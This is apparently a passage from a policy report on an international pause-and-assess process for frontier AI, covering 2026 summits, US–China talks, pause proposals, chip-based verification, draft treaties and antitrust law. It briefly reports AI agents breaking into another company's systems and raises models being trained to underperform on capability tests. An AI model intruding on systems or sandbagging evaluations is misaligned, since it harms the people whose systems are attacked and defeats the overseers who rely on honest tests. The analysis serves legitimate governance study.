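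Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm. These are useful preparations for an assessment, but the communiqué mentioned no promise to keep a model off the market until the evaluators had finished.

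The signatories included six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Leaders from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, but their countries are not on BetaKit's list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews (2026). Libnanews also reports that the communiqué had no timetable or penalties.

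The Paris signatories include only some of those who could release the technology. Two of the most important developers signed, but two others did not, and neither did the two governments with the most capable AI industries. China did sign an earlier Paris statement, from a summit in February 2025, along with 57 others, while the United States and Britain refused, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). That statement was about open, inclusive and ethical AI, and it committed its signatories to less than the later one.

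Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to bring more countries together in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards.

### The US–China dialogue

Only the United States and China could slow most frontier AI development by agreeing between themselves. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", which was to meet by November. The two governments would also create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear how serious an incident would have to be for them to use the channel.

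Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in prepared remarks on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He added that there should be no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

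This is the nearest the two governments have come to a joint assessment. Exchanging methods could later help each side trust the other's test results. But Bessent did not say that either country would test the other's models, that they would examine any model together, or that a bad result would stop a release. Developers could carry on as before while officials exchanged methods.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to VOA, neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and for keeping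 AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The unwritten understanding is weaker than the one Xi and President Joe Biden reached in November 2024. They agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published statements saying so. "Major military actions" covers more than the use of nuclear weapons, but nobody has defined the phrase, and each side could deny having accepted the other's reading.

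The United States and China were also in dispute over computer chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

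### Calls for a pause

People outside government, and increasingly inside the companies, have asked for more than this. Their proposals differ mainly in what they would restrict and when the restrictions would end.

| Proposal | What it would hold back | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Uses and abilities that governments agree are unacceptable | No planned end |
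| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for the means to slow development | Not specified |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve its successors | After 60 to 90 days, unless a regulator extends it |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Models above successive levels of capability | When safeguards for that level are in place |

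The 2023 letter was the closest to a pause-and-assess process. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published it shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop. No developer paused. Like Ford's 1976 appeal on reprocessing, the letter set a minimum length for the pause but didn't specify who would decide whether to end it.

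The same institute published the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories, eventually more than 100,000, asked for a ban with two conditions for lifting it, but did not name anyone to judge whether either had been met. The conditions are also hard to meet together, since experts might agree that a system was safe while the public still opposed it. If scientists continue to disagree, the ban would in practice be close to permanent.

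More than 200 public figures signed the call for red lines, launched during the UN General Assembly's meetings in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an effectively enforced agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as launching nuclear weapons. With less than a month left, governments had reached no such general agreement, although the American and Chinese statements on human control address some of the same issues.

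In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading developers coordinate to slow or stop the training of frontier models, to gain time for safety research, according to Fudan University. The company argued that a real pause would need several companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. The objection is a fair comment on the company's own restraint, but it doesn't show that the condition is wrong, since the simple model of a rival who doesn't wait leads to the same condition.

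More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier" a month later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a request for preparation, which is easier to accept than a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics accused the signatories of being naive about China and of asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

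### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

Amodei set out a fuller plan on 12 September 2026 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators offices, laptops and the same kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress.

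He ranked possible agreements with rivals such as China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The US–China plan to exchange testing methods falls short of his middle option because it requires no tests.

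In his November essay he made proposals for American law. He wanted mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a regulator with the power to ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. His 60-to-90-day wait would apply to any much more capable model, with limited exceptions for safety work. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models beyond certain capability levels, which the authorities would set, until safety had improved to match. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of its article, sets out the details.

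This would amount to a national pause-and-assess process, with a deferral, an outside assessment and a body able to decide. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he thinks its benefits are too great to give up.

OpenAI's proposal came a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted adjustable limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and would raise them as safety methods improve. The first check would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that different laboratories calculate it differently. That is a serious weakness in a common limit, because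 the companies' figures would not be comparable.

Altman and Brockman did not say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the opinion article *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argued that limits of this kind will fail unless they are agreed globally, because a company with stricter standards falls behind. He expected any standard to need revision within a year or two.

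Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Altman had said in September that OpenAI didn't need an exemption from competition law before working on safety, but that is a narrower claim than saying competitors can legally agree to hold back products.

### Who opposes a slowdown

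President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. His administration has nevertheless restricted who can use or test American models when it saw a security risk, so it objects to sharing the decision with other governments rather than to deferral itself.

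Some in Congress disagree with him. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on lawmakers to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Several leaders had also called for a slower pace at the UN in September. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their words in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but wanted practical solutions to follow.

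The Chinese government calls for cooperation on AI safety but not for a pause. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stressed every country's equal right to develop and use AI, and it has consistently opposed American limits on chips. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind American ones, China has an obvious reason to be wary of a freeze, which would preserve the American lead. China would find it easier to accept a pause that applied only above a capability level it had not yet reached.

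Other critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, arguing that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas AI is now widely debated in public. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, sees a financial motive. Each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would help developers show investors how they will earn a profit. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November, also opposed a slowdown. Nvidia sells the equipment for new models and would lose orders if developers built fewer.

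Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. His example supports the view that companies can restrain themselves, but under this approach the company that stands to profit makes every decision. Two months later Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path".

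Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, opposes a pause on technical grounds. He spoke out against the 2023 letter, and in September 2026 he still told the French publication Alliancy that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a pause on these models would give up useful products to prevent a superintelligence they could never become. This is a good argument against a ban based only on superintelligence, but it is much less persuasive against the pauses of 2026, because existing models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

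## Whether such a process would suit advanced AI

The case for joining these separate delays, reports and talks into a pause-and-assess process for AI depends on six premises:

1. Developers take some distinct step that they can put off.
2. Only a few developers and governments have to hold back.
3. Participants can check that the others are holding back.
4. Experts can finish a useful study before events overtake it.
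5. The findings would change what governments and developers do.
6. The main states would rather hold back together than race.

If the six premises were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be only about 12 per cent. In practice, the premises affect one another. For example, governments that can check on their rivals will be more willing to hold back.

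### A step that developers can put off

When a government declined to sell a reprocessing plant, everyone knew what it was withholding. Advanced AI may become dangerous before its release, the step that seems equivalent to such a sale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once it exists they would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models.

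One option is to pause at an earlier step. A developer has to decide to start training a frontier model, which occupies thousands of chips. It also has to decide whether to use a model to improve its successors, a step Anthropic has promised to put off for 14 days. Publishing weights is the clearest step, because a developer does it once and can't undo it.

Training is the hardest of these to define, since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists. Most proposals therefore limit the amount of computing used for training, counted in arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

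Any limit on the computing used to train a model also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what once took 10²⁴. A limit based on tested abilities would be a better measure and wouldn't go out of date in this way, but governments could apply it only after the model existed, while a computing limit lets them stop development earlier.

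### How many have to hold back

Few companies can build the most capable models, and even fewer supply the hardware they need. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

Other developers are close behind, though, and many of them publish their weights. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September 2026 on an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi put its best model with published weights at 46.3, just ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. Nobody can convert those points directly into months, and the top score had risen from 53 to 58 within three weeks. Amodei's estimate that Chinese developers usually trail by six to 12 months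 is probably a better guide to how long a leader could wait.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Longer pauses therefore need more participants, ranging from a handful of companies in one or two countries for a pause of a few months to nearly every country for a pause of decades.

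Followers matter less if only the newest models are dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the defence researchers Kahn and Horowitz raise the possibility that models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most criminal and military purposes. If so, followers matter a great deal, and holding back only the leaders would protect people from relatively little.

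### Counting chips and inspecting nuclear plants

Inspectors would find secret AI work harder to detect than secret nuclear work, because software leaves no comparable physical trace. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London research institute Chatham House, point out that plutonium and enriched uranium give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can expose secret work by finding tiny traces of them.

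| | Nuclear plants | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips |
| Signs of a hidden site | Radioactive traces, large buildings | Power use, heat, purchase records |
| What a count can establish | Whether material is missing | Where the chips are, but not what they are doing |
| What someone could take away | Material, which is hard to move and handle | Model weights, which are easy to copy |

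Nuclear inspection is less exact than the comparison may suggest. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that separates eight tonnes a year, a measuring error of 1 per cent would equal ten times that amount. Inspectors deal with this by adding cameras, seals and frequent visits. AI inspectors could combine methods too. Scholefield and colleagues rank four by how feasible they are, starting with the easiest:

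- tracing chips through customs and financial records;
- looking for data centres from a distance, by their heat and power use;
- inspecting sites;
- building monitoring devices into the chips.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI training far more easily if governments set it near the frontier than if they set it well below. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations. By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can carry out 10²² operations in about a week. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, could therefore reach the limit in about a week. It would draw perhaps two megawatts, whereas the largest AI data centre in September 2026 drew about 946, according to the research group Epoch AI. A training run a thousand times larger would occupy 100,000 of these chips for about 16 weeks, and a government would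 find that much harder to hide.

After finding the chips, inspectors would also have to check how they are used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the machines, and later rely on tamper-resistant devices that engineers have yet to perfect. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments needn't wait for such devices, and suggest that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Audits would be a good check on known companies but would do little to find a secret military laboratory, and companies would have to trust the auditors with their most valuable secrets.

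Kahn and Horowitz doubt that chips are controllable enough. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and expect Chinese firms to eventually learn to make their own. Both are good reasons to doubt a limit meant to last decades, but they are weaker objections to one lasting a few months, because nobody can build a chip industry that quickly and smugglers would have to bring in a great many chips unnoticed in that time.

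### Seven doublings in 28 months

INFCE took 28 months. In 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. METR, which developed the measure, rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person and usually asks what length a model can manage half the time. (The British estimate used a success rate of 80 per cent.)

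At that pace, the length of tasks that models can do would double seven times in 28 months, a 128-fold increase. If experts began by studying a model that could do one-hour tasks, models could do tasks lasting more than three working weeks by the time the experts reported. The increase depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be 16-fold with the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, and about 760-fold with the 89 days it found in January 2026 for the period since 2024.

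The measure has other limits. METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and the best models had reached that point by spring 2026. Most of its tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, unlike much ordinary work. A model that fails half the time may be useless where mistakes have serious consequences. A model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous.

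A study as long as INFCE would mostly describe AI models that developers had already replaced. A narrower study could finish much sooner. The experts on nuclear testing took about seven weeks in 1958, but new data soon undermined some of their conclusions. A quick study of a changing technology therefore needs to be repeated.

Much of the delay in such studies comes before the experts start work. The UN General Assembly, for example, took about six months to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI. A permanent body with its staff, access and security clearances already in place could spend that time testing a model.

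A real deferral would also slow the change that experts were trying to keep up with. INFCE's participants kept building plants throughout the evaluation, but developers who stopped using a new model to build its successor would probably take longer to replace it. How much longer would depend on what other research they were still allowed to do.

### What findings could change

Experts who finish their assessment in time may still be unable to tell governments much about a model's risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Developers can't foresee every way someone might misuse a model, and small changes in how testers word a question can alter the results.

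Evidence of danger is also hard to interpret. In an argument summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti notes that a model is probably no help in making a biological weapon if it can't answer difficult questions about biology, but that answering them doesn't necessarily make it dangerous, because making a weapon takes more than that. He recommends first identifying the evidence that would persuade a sceptical official, then designing a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better at the relevant laboratory work with a model's help.

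Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers prove that a model is safe, as regulators do in other high-risk industries, instead of making governments prove that it isn't. Ideally, developers would show that they understand how the system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can yet do this. If governments demanded such proof, a pause might never end. Participants in a joint process would do better to agree, before they know whose model raises concerns, which test results would extend a deferral and which would end it.

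Some evidence suggests that findings can change what developers do with a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly, and Anthropic restricted Mythos because of what the model could do. INFCE's findings changed much less, but its participants had already spent billions on the plants under study. A developer with an unreleased model has also spent a great deal, but no customers rely on that model yet. It is unclear whether a company would accept bad findings as readily from a foreign government's experts as from its own staff.

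### Whether the main states want to hold back together

How strictly the United States and China would have to check each other's restraint depends on what each most wants. If each considers joint restraint the best outcome, each needs only reassurance that the other will stop. If each would most like to race ahead while the other waits, both may still prefer joint restraint to a race, but either will cheat unless it expects the other to notice. Checking would then have to be much stricter.

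Neither government had clearly expressed even the weaker preference by December 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the two governments weren't worried enough to agree to a halt. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests another difficulty. In 1946 the United States proposed to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that they also concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China could see a freeze on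 AI much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

Preferences can change quickly after a shock. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously discussed giving up national control of the atomic bomb, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. Every such plan failed, so the history shows that a political opportunity can appear suddenly, but not that governments will use it.

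In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest preparing for such a moment by building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development. Governments could build it without first agreeing to use it, so even a government that doubts the danger might want the option. Barnett and Scher think this path is safer than light regulation, an American national project, or a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. However, they describe their risk ratings as their own analysis and admit that a halt would be hard to carry out.

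The weakest of the six premises is that the main states would be willing to take part. The talks between the United States and China make this less implausible than it was in 2025, but each side gives up far less by exchanging test methods than by holding back a model.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Much of the thinking about international control of AI borrows from nuclear history, and critics object to the comparison. Kahn and Horowitz doubt that chips are as controllable as plutonium, and they see two other differences. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is as a weapon. A country also either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, so even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be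 an exception but call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

AI's value grows gradually, and no single model separates safe systems from dangerous ones, so it is harder to identify which step to defer. But a country also loses less from a short deferral, because it can fall three months behind without losing everything.

Afina and Lewis objected in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic or existential risk from AI, and that talk of such a risk was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that AI agents can do serious damage without anyone ordering it. They don't establish that AI could wipe out humanity, so the objection still applies to the most extreme claims.

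The models these critics prefer are closer to a pause-and-assess process than the titles of their articles suggest. Both articles recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a new drug off the market until its experts have assessed the evidence. Afina and Lewis also want an international body like the UN's climate panel. Together, a drug-style approval system and a climate-style panel would delay release and provide a joint study, though the panel wouldn't study the particular product awaiting approval.

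Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry precisely. It also helps people see what won't work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Many of the works stress the differences between the technologies, especially when they consider an AI version of the IAEA.

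Her argument works well for INFCE. It shows that a study without an exit rule or a negotiating text is easy to set aside, and that lesson doesn't depend on chips resembling plutonium. The comparison is much less reliable as a forecast, because INFCE's participants were mostly governments with state-backed nuclear industries, while AI development is led by private companies that can change direction within weeks.

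### Draft treaties and how they would end

Researchers began publishing designs for international limits on AI in 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, came closest to a pause-and-assess process. Under their scheme, a developer whose model showed dangerous capabilities in tests would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work. They would all resume once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

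Most of the others proposed standing limits. Miotti and Wasil drafted a treaty capping training at 10²¹ operations, a limit member states would review at least once a year in Geneva. Tolga Bilge proposed that a joint international laboratory carry out all training between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and that anything larger be banned. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a broad convention forbidding development that posed "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available.

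Two fuller designs followed in 2025. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, and Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the full text of an agreement to prevent superintelligence.

| Design | What it holds back | Who decides | Study | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Work related to a model with dangerous capabilities | Developers, or an auditor or regulator | Analysis of the danger during the pause | Agreed safety thresholds |
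| Computing cap, 2023 | Training above 10²¹ operations | Member states | Continuing research by a new organisation | No end date; yearly review of the cap |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Development of a model that poses unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes judge; states enforce | Audits of each model | None stated |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and related research | United States and China, by consensus | Reviews by a standing technical body | None; unlimited duration |

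None of the four designs includes a joint study with a deadline. Among those for governments, the conditional treaty comes closest, because public institutes would examine each large model during development, with at least partial access to its internal workings. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain what would happen if one country's institute approved a model and another's did not. The problem would arise quickly, since governments may let only their own institutes examine sensitive models closely, leaving the others to accept the results on trust.

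The draft agreement is much more detailed. A council of the United States and China would govern it, with room for other members later. Each country would have 120 days to register its larger groups of chips and move them into monitored sites. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

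Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. They suggest conditions for ending it, such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, but leave the details open. All members could attend a review conference every three years, but only the council could amend the agreement. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place indefinitely, much as a minority has kept the pause on whaling. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

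Scher and colleagues propose these terms because they believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could kill everyone, so a pause that ended too soon would be far worse than one that went on too long. A government less certain of this would want a fixed date on which to reconsider. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and shared information and moves on to advance notice of major training runs. The 2026 talks between the United States and China resemble the first stage of this route.

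Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 essay that recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would slow development without stopping it, so there would be no halt to lift.

### Competition law

Companies can't simply adopt such a scheme among themselves. Alaga and Schuett identified competition law as one of the main obstacles to coordinated pausing, and OpenAI's question to Congress suggests that it remained one in 2026.

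In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. If competitors plainly agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its merits. Safety is a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that only Congress could decide whether competition was harmful.

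EU competition law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler had reported the cartel and was not fined. The companies were holding back a cleaner technology rather than a dangerous one, but the case shows that competitors can break the law by jointly slowing a technology, even if they never discuss prices. The EU does allow agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but AI companies would have to prove that a pause qualified.

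Companies and governments can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. Companies can share safety research without agreeing to withhold products. Each can also decide independently to delay its own model after seeing published test results. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, though this wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages. Congress could pass an exemption, but it wouldn't apply in Europe. The safest course is for governments to order the delay, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals.

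### A 90-day deferral with a standing body

A workable process would have to be short, rest on national law and start from abilities that experts can test. The United States and China would be the core participants, joined by other countries that host frontier developers or make essential equipment. Each would require its developers to test new frontier models for a short list of named capabilities. The list might begin with three:

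- breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help;
- guiding a non-expert through the making of a biological weapon;
- carrying out the research for a more capable successor without human direction.

If a model had any of these capabilities, its developer would wait 90 days before releasing it, publishing its weights or using it to build other models. Safety work on the model could continue, and models without these capabilities would not be delayed. Ninety days is the upper end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for American law. It is also less than one doubling if the doubling time is four months.

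A standing assessment body would have 60 of the 90 days to determine whether the model had the capability and whether its safeguards held up when experts tried to defeat them. It would not decide how much risk was acceptable. Its staff would come from the participants' testing institutes and from countries with no frontier developer. They would work at the developer's premises, so nobody would have to send the weights abroad. They would publish the majority's reasons and those of any dissenters, leaving out details that might help an attacker.

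Governments would have the remaining 30 days to do that. The United States and China could jointly renew the deferral once, for another 90 days. If they agreed on nothing, the developer could offer the model as a paid service with the safeguards that the experts had tested. It could also use the model in its own research if it reported that work to the body, but it could not publish the weights for a further year. As under the G8's black-box rule for enrichment plants, customers could use the technology but not reproduce it. A government therefore couldn't force a longer pause or a full release by refusing to agree.

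Scher and colleagues would probably consider this process far too weak, because it lets developers train dangerous models and eventually use them to build better ones. This objection is serious if one mistake in training could be fatal. The process is better suited to dangers that people can measure in a finished model and reduce within a few months. Attacks on computer networks are a good example, since defenders can use the pause to repair software.

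Developers might also try to avoid the list by stopping just short of a capability or by training a model to do badly on the tests. The assessment body would therefore need the right to test models that developers had declared harmless, and advance notice of the largest training runs so it knew which models to expect.

### If a state stays out

Suppose one country refuses to join and its best developer is nine months behind the participants. If the participants made no progress for 90 days, their lead would fall to six months, and a renewal would reduce it to three. The actual loss would be smaller because they could continue other research, but three separate deferrals in quick succession could still use up most of the lead.

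The participants could limit that loss by ending a deferral early if an outside developer released a model with the same capability. Waiting longer would then prevent little harm, as in the simple model of a rival who doesn't wait. The assessment body could confirm the capability by testing the outsider's model, which would be easy if its weights were public. The participants could also refuse to sell the outsider advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Kahn and Horowitz think export controls only gain time before competitors catch up, but a 90-day deferral wouldn't need the controls to work for long.

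The draft agreement goes much further, allowing its members to sabotage or even bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort, whether or not that country had joined. Its halt might last for decades, and a single outsider could defeat it, so Scher and colleagues see no safe alternative to enforcement. Few governments would risk a war to protect a three-month delay. The longer a pause has to last, the more force its members may need to keep others from breaking it.

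If China did not take part in the process, a single deferral would still make sense while Chinese developers were at least six months behind, because they would be unlikely to release an equivalent model within 90 days. Repeated deferrals would not make sense, because each would narrow the gap and make it more likely that a Chinese model was released first. American companies would soon have a strong argument for abandoning the process.

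If the United States stayed out, the design would fail immediately. The leading developers are American, so the experts would be unable to test most of the models they needed to, and the other participants would be delaying the release of models less capable than those already on sale.
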